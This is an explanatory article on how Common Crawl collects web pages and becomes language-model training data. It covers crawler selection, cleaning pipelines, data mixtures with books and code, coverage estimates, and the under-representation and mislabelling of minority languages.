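# Bias and coverage gaps in Common Crawl, and mixing in books and code to offset them

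## What Common Crawl is and how it becomes training data

Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that copies pages from the public web and gives the copies away. Its archive, also called Common Crawl, grows by a new crawl roughly every month. A crawl is one long run of a crawler, a program that downloads web pages and collects the links on them to fetch later. The archive's main users today are developers of large language models, who need enormous amounts of text for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers without their own crawler mostly get that text from Common Crawl.

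The archive is not a representative sample of the web, the world's languages or what people think. Partly to make up for this, developers mix in books, computer code, encyclopedias and other text that people have selected or checked. Most of the published evidence is about whether the added text makes a model more capable, not whether it makes the model less biased.

### The archive

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007, after several years at Google. According to Stefan Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024), he started it because he worried that Google's hold on data would make the company a "monopoly of innovation". Elbaz wanted researchers and small companies to have the kind of crawl that only the big search engines could afford, and did not intend it for training AI.

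Common Crawl says it began collecting pages in 2008 and that Amazon has hosted the archive for free since 2012. In 2019 Google built C4, a cleaned corpus, from a single crawl and trained its T5 models on it. In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3 largely on Common Crawl pages, and demand for the archive then rose sharply. The organisation had one employee at about that time and has around 18 now. At least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 used filtered versions of the archive, according to a Mozilla Foundation count that Common Crawl cites. Common Crawl says the whole collection holds over 300 billion pages, counting many addresses more than once.

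The newest crawl ran from 6 to 19 November 2026. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.20 billion pages, or 382.14 TiB of uncompressed content (a TiB, or tebibyte, is about 1.1 trillion bytes). The pages came from 41.2 million hosts (individual site names such as en.wikipedia.org) under 34.2 million registered domains. About 768 million of the addresses were new to the archive. The other two thirds, approximately, were repeat visits, so combining crawls adds less new text than their page counts suggest.

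Each crawl comes in three main formats. WARC files hold the raw responses from the servers, WAT files hold metadata and links, and WET files hold plain text that Common Crawl has extracted. For November, the compressed sizes are 87.78, 14.26 and 6.03 TiB, so the text takes up about a fifteenth as much space as the raw responses.

Common Crawl's design limits what it collects. The crawler cuts off any file at 5 MiB (1 MiB before March 2025). It fetches mostly HTML, with few PDFs or images, and takes only a sample of pages from each site, favouring domains that are fewer links away from the rest of the web. Even Wikipedia is only partly included. Common Crawl also deliberately keeps hate speech and similar material because, as the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) explains, some researchers want to study it. Language model developers generally don't want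 it in their training data, so they clean the archive first.

### From page to token

A token is the unit of text that a model reads, either a word or part of a word. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives counts for nearly every step between archive and token, so we can follow a single page through the process. For example, a gardening club might publish an English page on pruning apple trees, along with a translation into a regional minority language.

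Both pages reach the archive as HTML, with menus and a cookie notice around the advice. The first step is to extract the text. The Olmo team ran the raw WARC files from 104 crawls through a program that strips out the markup and keeps the readable text. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection wrote its own extractor because open-source ones often garble or drop mathematics and code.

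The Olmo team next applied simple rules to discard pages from addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, and pages full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases. In the next step, language identification, a small classifier labeled the language of each page. The team kept only English, so the translated pruning page is dropped here, however good it is. After these steps, 38.8 billion of the 252.6 billion documents remained. Reflection instead routed its non-English pages through a separate set of filters, and SK Telecom kept a large Korean corpus beside the English one for its model A.X K2.

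The English page next goes through deduplication. If the crawler visited the club's page in twenty different months, the pool holds up to twenty copies. Removing exact copies took the pool from 38.7 to 12.8 billion documents. A second pass compared short fingerprints of documents to find near-copies, such as the same article under two different headers, and left 9.8 billion. A third pass cut passages of 500 bytes or more within documents that also appeared elsewhere, removing another 14% of the text.

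The remaining steps are sorting and sampling. One classifier assigned each page to one of 24 topics and another scored its quality, and the team split every topic into twenty quality tiers. The quality classifier was trained on question-and-answer collections and chatbot conversations as positive examples and ordinary web text as negative examples, so the score reflects how closely a page resembles the positive examples. A page that explains pruning probably scores higher than the minutes of the club's annual meeting.

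The team then dropped low tiers and repeated high ones, up to seven times. The cleaned pool held 8.14 trillion tokens, and the model trained on 4.51 trillion tokens from 3.15 billion of the pool's documents. Those documents are about 1.2% of the original captures, although many of the removed captures were copies of pages that remained.

Reflection cleaned its data in a different order, with a similarly large reduction. It started with 245 billion raw pages from Common Crawl and commercial providers and removed exact copies first, which left 100.8 trillion tokens of English text. Removing near-copies cut this to 47.0 trillion, filtering by rules cut it to 14.9 trillion, and a quality classifier cut it to 6.7 trillion. If something is missing from a web corpus, either the crawler never fetched it or a cleaning step removed it, and nobody can tell which from the finished corpus alone.

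### What goes into a mixture

Developers rarely pretrain a model on web text alone. They use a mixture, which is a set of sources that each have a mixing weight, the share of training tokens that comes from that source. OpenAI published the mixture for GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). An epoch, in the last column, is one full pass over a source.

| Source | Mixing weight | Tokens available | Epochs |
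|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 60% | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (pages behind collected links) | 22% | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 8% | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 8% | 55 billion | 0.43 |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3 billion | 3.4 |

OpenAI weighted the datasets by its view of their quality, not by their size. Training went through Wikipedia more than three times but used less than half of the Common Crawl text. Common Crawl supplied 82% of the available tokens and 60% of the tokens GPT-3 trained on, so the widely repeated claim that it supplied more than 80% of GPT-3's tokens is true only of the available tokens.

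Newer open mixtures still rely on web text. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) lists the make-up of four public mixtures, including C4, which is entirely web text. The table below includes two others from that list, Marin and Hugging Face's SmolLM3, and uses the Olmo team's own figures for its final mixture. It also includes Beam and *UltraBERT* (2026), a model that encodes text for other programs to use.

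| Mixture | Web text | Code | Mathematics | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin, first phase | 92.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% | Yamaguchi and colleagues |
| SmolLM3, first stage | 79.8% | 12.0% | 3.0% | Yamaguchi and colleagues |
| Olmo 3, final mixture | 76.1% | 6.9% | 3.4% | *Olmo 3* |
| UltraBERT | 66.9% | 14.0% | 2.9% | *UltraBERT* |
| Beam | 40.0% | 35.5% | 23.9% (all science and mathematics) | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

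Web text is the largest category in every row, but only narrowly for Beam. Its 40% combines 35% English and 5% multilingual web text, and code has a slightly larger share than the English part alone. The categories also overlap, since some of Beam's code and science text comes from web pages, and most of the Olmo 3 text listed in the table as mathematics is a specially processed part of Common Crawl.

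The web's share seems to be falling in some model families. Over 95% of the previous Olmo model's pretraining tokens came from the web, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). Academic PDFs, which now make up 13.6%, account for much of the drop since then. The share can also change within a single training run. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) puts web text at 69.9% of the first stage and only about 10% of the last stages. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), by contrast, the web remains the largest source in both stages of general pretraining. These examples all come from developers who publish their mixtures. OpenAI stopped doing so with GPT-4, and Baack found that leading companies increasingly withhold this information.

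Unlike code, books have almost disappeared from these mixtures as a separately listed source. They made up 16% of GPT-3's training tokens, but only 0.66% in the first stage of A.X K2. Olmo 3 includes no book collection except the open textbooks of Wikibooks, which together with Wikipedia supply 0.04% of its mixture. Some books may still be among the PDFs that developers now convert to text in bulk.

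### Better ability and less bias are different aims

Developers say they add curated data mostly to make models more capable. OpenAI found lightly filtered Common Crawl text worse than curated text, and added known good sources to raise quality and "increase its diversity". Diversity here seems to mean more kinds of writing, since English Wikipedia adds no text in the languages that the crawl misses. *The Pile* (2021), an early open mixture, includes books for their long-range context and coherent storytelling, and scientific papers so that models learn the typesetting language LaTeX. Developers add code mainly to improve programming. Reflection built Beam for coding, reasoning and work as an agent, and more than a third of the model's training tokens are code.

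Encyclopedias supply facts in compact form, and a full download of Wikipedia also includes the articles that the crawler skipped. Similarly, the Olmo team's own crawl for academic PDFs adds documents in a format that Common Crawl mostly leaves out. Mixing in other sources can therefore improve coverage even when nobody is trying to reduce bias.

Baack concludes that relying less on Common Crawl and more on curated datasets "could lead to better outcomes" on bias and harm. The Mozilla Foundation, where Baack worked, made much the same recommendation. The hypothesis is reasonable, but it is based on interviews and documents, and Baack did not train any models to test it.

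A mixture can also serve one aim without serving the other. The Olmo team chose its proportions by predicting which mixture would do best on tests of mathematics, code and question answering. The chosen mixture had a much larger share of science and software text. It raised the average score, but its web text was still all in English.

"Bias" has several meanings in this literature. Suppose the gardening club's second language, L, is the language of 5% of the people a developer wants to serve.

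Much of what people have written in L may be in printed books and newspapers that never went online. This is a *coverage gap*, meaning that the text exists but the corpus has none or almost none of it. If L makes up 2% of the corpus but 5% of people speak it, there is also a *corpus skew*. A skew always depends on the reference distribution, which is the make-up one compares the corpus with. If L also accounts for 2% of web pages, the same corpus shows no skew relative to the web.

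*Base-model bias*, which many papers call upstream or intrinsic bias, is bias the model has after pretraining alone. The developer could test for it by writing pairs of unflattering sentences that differ only in whether the person speaks L or the majority language, then checking whether the model assigns a higher probability to the sentence about the speaker of L. *Downstream bias* appears after the developer has trained the model further and applied it to a task, for example if the model sorts job applications and ranks speakers of L below equally qualified applicants.

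Fixing one of these problems doesn't necessarily fix the next. For example, a developer could bring L up to 5% of the corpus by adding century-old novels that portray its speakers as simpletons. That would remove the skew but might well make the base-model bias worse.

Mixing changes corpus skew directly, and here the effect is plain arithmetic. Write wᵢ for the mixing weight of source i, with all the weights adding up to 1, and pᵢ(g) for the share of group g in the tokens of that source, measured after cleaning. The share of g in the whole mixture is then

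q(g) = Σᵢ wᵢ · pᵢ(g)

If L makes up 2% of the web text and 10% of a book collection, and the developer gives books a weight of 0.2 and web text a weight of 0.8, then q(L) = 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.036, or 3.6%. This is a little over half of the way from 2% to 5%. Reaching 5% would require a weight of 0.375 for books, more than twice their weight in GPT-3's training mix. Because q(g) is a weighted average, no choice of weights can raise L above 10%, its share of the book collection.

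The formula counts all training tokens, including repeats. If the book collection is small, a higher weight means more epochs over the same books, so the share of L rises even though no new text in L is added.

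## Measuring how much of the web the crawl reaches

Nobody can say what percentage of the web Common Crawl holds, because the web has no fixed size. Servers build many pages on request, using the visitor's cookies, location and search terms, so even one site can produce endless pages. In *CC as % of the web?*, Allison (2025) asked Common Crawl's mailing list for an estimate, and Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh replied, "0%, to quite a few decimal places". It is still possible to estimate how much of the reachable web the crawler collects, which depends first on how it chooses pages.

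### How the crawler chooses pages

Each month the crawler has far more addresses to choose from than it can fetch. Nagel (2023), Common Crawl's crawl engineer, wrote in *Common Crawl* that an average crawl of 3 billion pages links to more than 25 billion different addresses. At that time the crawler sampled about 4 billion candidates from links in the previous crawl and another 4 billion from sitemaps, the files where sites list their own pages. A one-day exploratory crawl supplied about 1.5 billion more by starting from the home pages of 40 million hosts and domains, called *seeds*, and following links for nine rounds. The crawler has almost no way to find a site that is not among the seeds and has no links from fetched pages.

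Since 2017 Common Crawl has ranked domains by *harmonic centrality*, a score for how few links separate a domain from all the others:

H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x), summed over every other domain y

Here d(y, x) is the smallest number of links needed to get from y to x. A domain that links directly to x adds 1, a domain two links away adds 1/2, and a domain with no route to x adds nothing. Common Crawl prefers this score to PageRank, Google's original measure, because link spam distorts it less.

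A single link from the well-connected part of the web can raise a domain's score far more than all the links within an isolated community. Suppose 200 gardening clubs all link to each other, but no other domain links to them. Each club scores 199. If a directory that a million other domains link to then adds a link to one of the clubs, that club gains about half a million points, and every other club, one link further away, gains about a third of a million.

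A domain's rank determines its budget, which is the number of pages the crawler may take from it. Nagel gives these limits for 2022, with a logarithmic scale for the domains in between:

| Limit per crawl | Top domains | Domains below rank 64 million, or new |
|---|---|---|
| Pages per domain | 35 million | 1,000 |
| Pages per host | 150,000 | 800 |
| Subdomains | 500,000 | 6 |

The cap on subdomains protects the crawl against spam. In October 2017 the crawler fetched 56 million pages, 1.5% of that crawl, from a network of linked spam sites. But the cap also limits coverage of blogging services that give each writer a subdomain. If a small regional service ranks low and has 3,000 blogs, a crawl can include only six of them.

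Individual pages get a score too, based on their domain's rank. According to Baack, the crawler raises the score of pages that are new or that it has not fetched for a while, and the cut-off score varies with the monthly quota. Common Crawl (2026) explains that the crawler estimates how fast each page changes and gradually reduces how often it revisits pages that rarely change. A page missing from the latest crawl may therefore be in an older one.

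Baack argues that this automated discovery makes content from digitally marginalised communities less likely to be included. One reason is that Common Crawl computes the ranks from links in its own three most recent crawls. Links on pages the crawler isn't allowed to fetch don't count, so when a community shares its links mainly on Facebook, which blocks the crawler, those links don't raise any site's rank. The problem can also reinforce itself, because when the crawler takes few pages from a low-ranking site, it records few of that site's links, and the sites those links point to rank lower.

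The crawler runs in Virginia, and Nagel reports that it is also biased toward sites hosted nearby because their pages arrive sooner. Pages took an average of 0.90 seconds to fetch from .us domains and 1.95 seconds from Vietnam's .vn domains.

Common Crawl has begun to add seeds by hand. Its *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025) reports that volunteers had contributed over 4,700 addresses in languages other than English by September 2025. Its *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026) describes a later, larger donation. Both contributions are small compared with 40 million home pages, but the gardening clubs example suggests that a few well-chosen seeds can help the crawl reach a whole group of sites.

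The crawl's coverage of well-linked sites is also incomplete. The crawler waits at least five seconds between requests to the same host, so a 14-day crawl can make at most about 242,000 requests to any one host. Common Crawl notes that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented.

Many fetch attempts also fail. In Nagel's figures, a fetch list of 4 billion addresses on 45 million domains yielded 3 billion pages from 35 million domains. Many domains yield no pages in a given month. Common Crawl's link graph for June to August 2026 contains 119.7 million domains, while Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports pages from 33.1 million, or 28% of that number. Some of the rest are surely spam or parked domains whose absence doesn't matter, but we can't tell how many from these totals.

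### Estimating coverage from repeated crawls

*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) uses the overlap between repeated crawls to estimate how much of the web a crawl reaches. Ecologists use the same reasoning to count the fish in a lake. If they catch, mark and release 100 fish, then catch another 100 and find that 20 have marks, the first catch was about a fifth of the population, so the lake holds about 500 fish. Applying this to the web is more complicated because pages appear and disappear between crawls.

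In their model, an urn holds the N pages that a crawler could reach, and each crawl draws M of them at random. The *coverage* is c = M/N. Between one crawl and the next, a share α of the pages survives and new pages replace the others. If a page is in the first crawl, the chance that it still exists t steps later is αᵗ, and the chance that the later crawl then draws it is c. The *containment*, or share of the first crawl that appears again in the later one, is therefore on average

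g(t) = c · αᵗ

Nobody can observe N directly, but anyone with the lists of addresses can compute the containment for every pair of crawls. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line, log g(t) = log c + t · log α. The slope gives the survival rate α, and extending the line back to t = 0 gives the coverage c.

The team tried this on 15 crawls of German university websites from 2013 to 2021. The line fitted well and implied that 73% of addresses survive each year and that a single crawl captured about 46% of the pages within reach. About a third of the addresses in one crawl should therefore appear again a year later (0.46 × 0.73 ≈ 0.34).

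The method assumes that each crawl draws pages roughly at random. If a crawler could reach a billion pages but fetched the same million every month, its containment would be 100% and the formula would estimate its coverage at 100%, although the true figure would be 0.1%. Common Crawl keeps returning to its top-ranked domains, so it is poorly described by a single urn from which every page is equally likely to be drawn.

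*Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) deals with this by adding a second measurement, the *discovery curve*, which is the cumulative number of distinct domains found after each successive crawl. If every domain had the same chance of appearing, containment and the discovery curve would give the same c and α. On 51 Common Crawl crawls from 2020 to 2025, they gave clearly different values. Containment mostly reflects domains that keep coming back, while the discovery curve mostly reflects domains that are new to the crawler.

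The two measurements agreed much better once the researchers split the urn in two. In the new model, a share κ of the domains forms a *core* that never disappears and that every crawl includes. The other domains form a *shell*, with its own coverage c′ and survival rate α′. The formula that the researchers fit to containment is then

g(t) = κ + (1 − κ) · c′ · (α′)ᵗ

In both measurements, κ was about 0.4, so roughly 40% of the domains in the urn belong to the core. For the German archive, the researchers counted pages instead of domains, and the core was only about 6% of the pages.

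Since a crawl takes the whole core but only part of the shell, the core takes up more than its fair share of each crawl. Write μ for that share:

μ = κ / (κ + (1 − κ) · c′)

With a core of 0.4 and a shell coverage of 0.78, this comes to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.78) = 0.4 / 0.868, or about 46%.

This result is approximate, partly because it isn't entirely clear which fit produced the 0.78. Paris and colleagues report it as Common Crawl's coverage, alongside 0.51 for the German archive. The 0.51 comes from that archive's core-and-shell fit, so the 0.78 is most likely a shell coverage too. They don't say whether they obtained it from containment or from the discovery curve, and the two still give different results for the shell. If the shell coverage were 0.6, for example, the core would make up 53% of each crawl.

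The containment formula also seems to have an error. Containment is a share of one crawl, so over long gaps it should level off at μ, the core's share of a crawl, rather than at κ, its share of the urn. If the fitted 0.4 is μ, the core makes up 40% of each crawl and about 34% of the urn. The discovery curve, whose formula does use μ, also gives a κ of about 0.4, but less precisely. The core probably makes up between 40% and 50% of each crawl.

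The model supports combining crawls when building a corpus. A shell domain that stays online has a 22% chance of being absent from one crawl, but only about a 1% chance of being absent from three in a row (0.22³). The 1% figure is optimistic for thinly linked sites. The remaining disagreement about the shell suggests that its domains do not all have the same chance of being absent, and those near the bottom of the ranking are probably absent from more crawls than average.

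The biggest limitation is that the urn contains only the domains the crawler counts as eligible. Suppose a community has 1,000 domains and the crawler has found 100 of them. A coverage of 78% then means 78 of those 100 domains, or 7.8% of the community's total, and the crawl data would contain no sign of the other 900. Estimated coverage can therefore be high for the communities the crawler misses most.

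### What goes missing inside a site

A count of domains includes a site once the crawler has one page from it, though the rest of the site may be missing or archived without its content. The crawler has no accounts, so it gets only the login form of a members' forum. Other sites send a nearly empty page with scripts that load the text afterwards. As Thompson explained in reply to Allison, Common Crawl looks only at the first response, which is often very different from the page a visitor sees. In both cases the server can report success, and the archive then counts the response as a page.

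Content delivery networks, which keep copies of a site's pages on servers around the world, can put the site out of the crawl's reach by turning away traffic that looks automated. Their default settings, and those of web firewalls, now silently block crawlers that collect AI training data, according to *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (Burns, 2026). The owner of a small site may therefore be blocking these crawlers without having decided to. Other owners refuse openly in robots.txt, a file that specifies which crawlers may fetch a site's pages. Some send legal letters, Common Crawl's technology chief Greg Lindahl told Nayak (2025) in *Inquiry Regarding Missing Websites in Common Crawl*.

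The crawler often fetches a PDF but keeps only the beginning. The old limit of 1 MiB was enough for most web pages but not for a long report. In *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, Foppiano (2026) measured this loss on 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl, using a public collection for which other researchers had downloaded the cut-off files again in full. The limit had affected 23% of the PDFs, but those PDFs contained 63% of the text. The share of text was higher because of long documents, with files of more than 50 pages making up 5% of the collection but holding 54% of its text.

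Having the first megabyte of a PDF rarely helps. Foppiano cut the complete files at 1 MiB again and ran two common extraction programs on the fragments. One of them, PyMuPDF, recovered 11.4% of the text, and the other, PDFium, recovered 1.4%. PDFium refused to open nearly all of the fragments. PyMuPDF opened them and reported a page count, but got no text at all from 72%, because the contents of the pages lay beyond the cut. The loss is the affected share of the text times the part that a program fails to recover:

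0.63 × (1 − 0.114) ≈ 56% with PyMuPDF, and 0.63 × (1 − 0.014) ≈ 62% with PDFium

More than half of the text in the PDFs the crawler found was unusable, although more than three quarters of the files were intact.

Today's limit of 5 MiB would still cut off 6% of the same 2021 PDFs, and that 6% contains 30% of the text. The two programs recovered 13.2% and 2.4% of the text from a large sample of these longer fragments, so roughly 26% to 29% of all the text in the 2021 PDFs would be lost. PDFs in current crawls may differ in size, and nobody has repeated the measurement on them. Foppiano doubts that raising the limit further would help much, since the documents with most of the missing text are also the largest, and recommends fetching large PDFs separately. A developer can also download the cut-off files again from their original addresses, if they still exist.

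### Estimating coverage for a website or a community

Estimates of how much of a single site the crawl covers depend heavily on how one counts. Allison (2020), in *Incomplete crawl of a specific website?*, looked up the site of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the December 2019 crawl and found 128,406 addresses. Google estimated that the site had 1.2 million files and Bing 1.8 million, so the crawl held between 7% and 11%. Nagel then combined all the 2019 crawls and counted about 361,000 distinct addresses, which raises the share to between 20% and 30%. (Nagel wrote "million", evidently by mistake, since the ten largest hosts in the message add up to about 342,000.) The December crawl had only 7 PDFs from the site, while the search engines estimated 51,000 and 64,000.

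For a community, such as the speakers of one language or the local newspapers of one region, a reasonable procedure is as follows.

1. List the community's sites from sources that don't depend on the crawl, such as membership lists, library catalogues or local directories. If the list is long, draw a random sample of perhaps 50 sites. This is the only step that can reveal sites the crawler has never found.

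2. Look up each site in the Host Index. As Common Crawl's *Introducing the Host Index* (2025) explains, it has one row per crawl for every host that Common Crawl knows about, with counts of successful and failed fetches. A site without a row is probably unknown to the crawler. If a site has a row but no successful fetches, the status codes and the robots.txt files, which Common Crawl has archived since 2016, may show why.

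3. Count the distinct addresses captured over at least a year of crawls, using Common Crawl's URL Index. Remove tracking codes from the addresses first. Search Engine Journal describes a site owner who found that the archive's only copy of one article was stored under an address from a newsletter link, with the tracking codes still attached.

4. Find out how many pages each site really has. An accurate sitemap is the best source, and the site owner in the previous step used one to find that the July crawl held 42 of the site's 97 pages. But many sites have no sitemap. In Behrendt (2022), in *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, Nagel says that the crawler got addresses from the sitemaps of about 12 million domains, out of more than 30 million that it crawled. For the others, ask the owner or use a search engine's estimate as a rough guide.

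5. Open a random sample of the captured pages and check that the text is there. Discount login forms, empty pages and PDFs that the index marks as truncated.

6. Add up the usable pages across all the sites and divide by the total number of pages, counting the sites that the crawler missed as zero. If the 50 sites have 20,000 pages, and the crawls hold 5,000 of them, of which four fifths are usable, the coverage is 4,000 / 20,000, or 20%. Where the sites publish many long PDFs, count words instead of pages.

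## Measuring which languages and varieties are missing

Common Crawl publishes the share of pages in each language for every crawl. A program called CLD2 (Compact Language Detector 2) identifies up to three languages for each HTML page, and the statistics count only the first. A two-line page counts as much as a long report, so the shares don't measure how much text there is in each language.

English is by far the most common language in Common Crawl, with 42.08% of CC-MAIN-2025-47, the crawl from week 47 of 2025, compared with 6.48% for Russian, the next most common (San Martín, 2025, *Toward human-centered AI-assisted terminology work*). By July 2026 the English share was 40.58% (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026, *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*).

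### Comparing pages with speakers

If the reference distribution is the world's speakers, a simple measure of skew is the *representation ratio*:

R = share of pages in the language / share of people who speak it

A ratio of 1 means that a language has pages in proportion to its speakers. The page shares and speaker numbers below come from *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), which tests models' command of 30 languages. The page shares are for crawl 12 of 2026, the speaker numbers include second-language speakers, and the ratios assume a world population of 8.3 billion.

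| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of world population | Share of pages | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.0045% | 0.038% | 8.5 |
| English | 1,500 | 18% | 41.06% | 2.3 |
| Arabic | 370 | 4.5% | 0.65% | 0.15 |
| Tamil | 85 | 1.0% | 0.049% | 0.05 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.16% | 0.003% | 0.02 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.96% | 0.010% | 0.01 |

English has about 220 times as many pages per speaker as Tagalog. At these shares, a crawl of 2.14 billion pages, the size of the August 2026 crawl, would have one English page for every 1.7 speakers and one Tagalog page for every 370.

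The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to its number of pages. Icelandic has more pages per speaker than English, probably because Icelanders are well connected and run their schools, newspapers and government in Icelandic. Tagalog has over 200 times as many speakers as Icelandic but about a quarter as many pages. Burkert and colleagues point out that the Philippine internet is largely in English.

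Burkert and colleagues had models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back. Translation quality rose with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl pages, with a correlation of 0.86. The crawl is probably not the only cause, because developers also put more work into the bigger languages after pretraining. The test measures translation ability, so a poor result for Tamil doesn't necessarily mean that a model is biased against Tamils.

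Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* estimates how many people have a native language with less than 0.1% of the pages, but its figure is hard to check. An automated research tool produced the estimate. The tool listed 122 language codes below the 0.1% line but found speaker numbers for only seven of them, about 114 million people in all. It took the 1.7 billion from a separate calculation that it doesn't show.

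Sixteen of Burkert and colleagues' 30 languages each make up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, and together they have about 280 million speakers. Marathi, Telugu, Gujarati, Kannada, Oriya, Malayalam and Panjabi have another 420 million or so in India. All seven are rarer than Tamil on Indian websites, and Tamil makes up only 0.049% of the crawl, so they are almost certainly below 0.1% too. The rough total of 700 million is inflated by second-language speakers, but it leaves out Amharic, Hausa, Javanese and thousands of smaller languages, so the true number of people who speak languages below 0.1% is probably over a billion.

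### Too little published, or too little captured?

A language can have a low ratio because its speakers publish little in it online, or because the crawler and its labels miss what they publish. To separate these causes, we can split the ratio in two:

R = publication × capture

Here *publication* is the language's share of the web divided by its share of speakers, and *capture* is its share of the crawl divided by its share of the web. If 1% of people speak a language that makes up 0.1% of the web and 0.05% of the crawl, then publication is 0.1, capture is 0.5 and R is 0.05.

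For languages with a sizeable web presence, capture seems to be close to 1. Mortazavi and colleagues compared Common Crawl's page shares for July 2026 with independent estimates from W3Techs, a survey of websites, for the same month. English accounted for 40.6% of Common Crawl's pages and 49.6% of the websites whose language W3Techs could identify. The corresponding shares were 1.35% and 1.6% for Turkish, 0.70% and 0.9% for Persian, and 0.65% and 0.6% for Arabic. Dividing the page shares by the website shares gives capture ratios between 0.8 and 1.1. This is only a rough check because websites and pages are different units, but it gives no sign that the crawl is more English than the web.

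W3Techs rounds to a tenth of a percent and lists even Hindi at under 0.1% in its latest figures, so rarer languages need another source. The best is *The desertic web of indigenous, vernacular, local or minority languages* (2026), by the Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity on the Internet (OBDILCI). OBDILCI obtained lists of the domains under country and regional endings, such as .in for India, and ran a language-detection program on them. Because it started from lists instead of links, it avoided the crawler's bias toward well-linked sites.

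OBDILCI calls its main figure a percentage of pages, but it counts language versions of websites. A site with English and Hindi versions counts once for each language, even if the Hindi version is a single page.

| Language | Domain | Share of local population who speak it | Share of language versions | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | .eus (Basque Country) | 36% | 36.4% | 1.0 |
| Tamil | .in (India) | 5.3% | 0.79% | 0.15 |
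| Papiamento | .cw (Curaçao) | 92% | 11.5% | 0.13 |
| Hindi | .in (India) | 42% | 3.8% | 0.09 |
| Haitian Creole | .ht (Haiti) | 95% | 3.4% | 0.04 |
| Guarani | .py (Paraguay) | 88% | 0.13% | 0.001 |
| Umbundu | .ao (Angola) | 23% | 0% | 0 |

Even a perfect crawler would therefore find far too little text in most of these languages. The speakers of eleven major Indian languages add up to 88% of India's population, but those languages make up 7% of the language versions of sites under .in, while English makes up 73%. About 6.5% of Indian sites are multilingual, compared with 15% of websites worldwide according to OBDILCI's *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM*. Basque is much better represented under .eus, but Basque organisations set up that domain specifically for their language and culture, so the result may not hold for Basque businesses with .com or .es addresses.

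OBDILCI's results also call for caution because it could use only 18,181 of the 59,628 domains under .africa, and because many speakers write mostly on social media or in private messages, which a survey of domains doesn't cover. Its language detector recognizes only about 220 languages. It found Haitian Creole but no Guadeloupean Creole under Guadeloupe's domain, for example. But in Cape Verde, OBDILCI also looked for the language tags that site owners write into their pages. It found no tag for Kabuverdianu, which 82% of the population speaks, and only one site in the language among more than 1,100. Detection errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

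Where publication is this low, better crawling can't fill the gap, and neither can repeating the few available pages during training.

### Why labels fail on rare languages

Common Crawl labels languages with CLD2, which recognises about 160 of them. It doesn't recognise Sardinian or Chokwe, which has 2.4 million speakers in Angola, so neither appears in Common Crawl's language statistics, however many pages the crawler fetches. For closely related languages, the label can depend on the script. When García Romero (2023) asked Common Crawl's mailing list about the labels in *Doubt about supported languages in CC*, Nagel ran CLD2 on the same passage in two scripts, and it labelled the Latin version Bosnian and the Cyrillic version Serbian.

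Even for languages a program does recognise, a small error rate can ruin the results if the language is rare. Suppose 1 page in 100,000 is in a certain language. The program correctly labels 90% of those pages (its *recall*) and wrongly gives the same label to 0.01% of all other pages (its *false-positive rate*).

A crawl of 100 million pages then contains 1,000 pages in the language, and the program finds 900 of them. It also puts the label on about 10,000 of the other 99,999,000 pages. Of the 10,900 pages with the label, only about 8% are really in the language. This percentage is the *precision* of the label. In general, for a language with true share π, recall r and false-positive rate f:

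precision = π·r / (π·r + (1 − π)·f)

For 90% of the labelled pages to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in a million, a hundred times lower than in the example.

False positives also inflate the language statistics. In the example, the reported share would be 0.0109% when the true share is 0.001%, so the representation ratio would be about eleven times too high. The true ratios of very small languages may therefore be even lower than reported. The reported share does limit how high the false-positive rate can be, because the wrongly labelled pages can't outnumber all the pages with that label. Fijian has 0.0001% of the pages in Burkert and colleagues' data, so CLD2 wrongly labels at most about one page in a million as Fijian, though that could still be every page with the label.

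Errors of this kind often involve scraps of text that are common on the web but rare in the clean text that developers use to train language identifiers. In examples from Common Crawl's blog post *CommonLID* (2026), one program labelled an English citation of a Nigerian news article as Dagbani, a language of Ghana, and a French list of rating categories ("cleanliness", "comfort" and so on) was labelled as Maltese. For many small languages the only training text is a Bible translation, which doesn't look much like a web page.

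Careful filtering helps. *GlotCC* is a web corpus for minority languages. Its developers built GlotLID, a language identifier with over 2,000 labels that can also reject text as noise, and then removed lists, repetitive pages and pages that seemed to mix languages. *GlotCC* (2024) reports that in an audit of 653 of the resulting collections, an average of 93% of the text was in the right language, with a median of 100%. An audit like this measures only precision, because pages that the filters wrongly removed don't appear in the collections.

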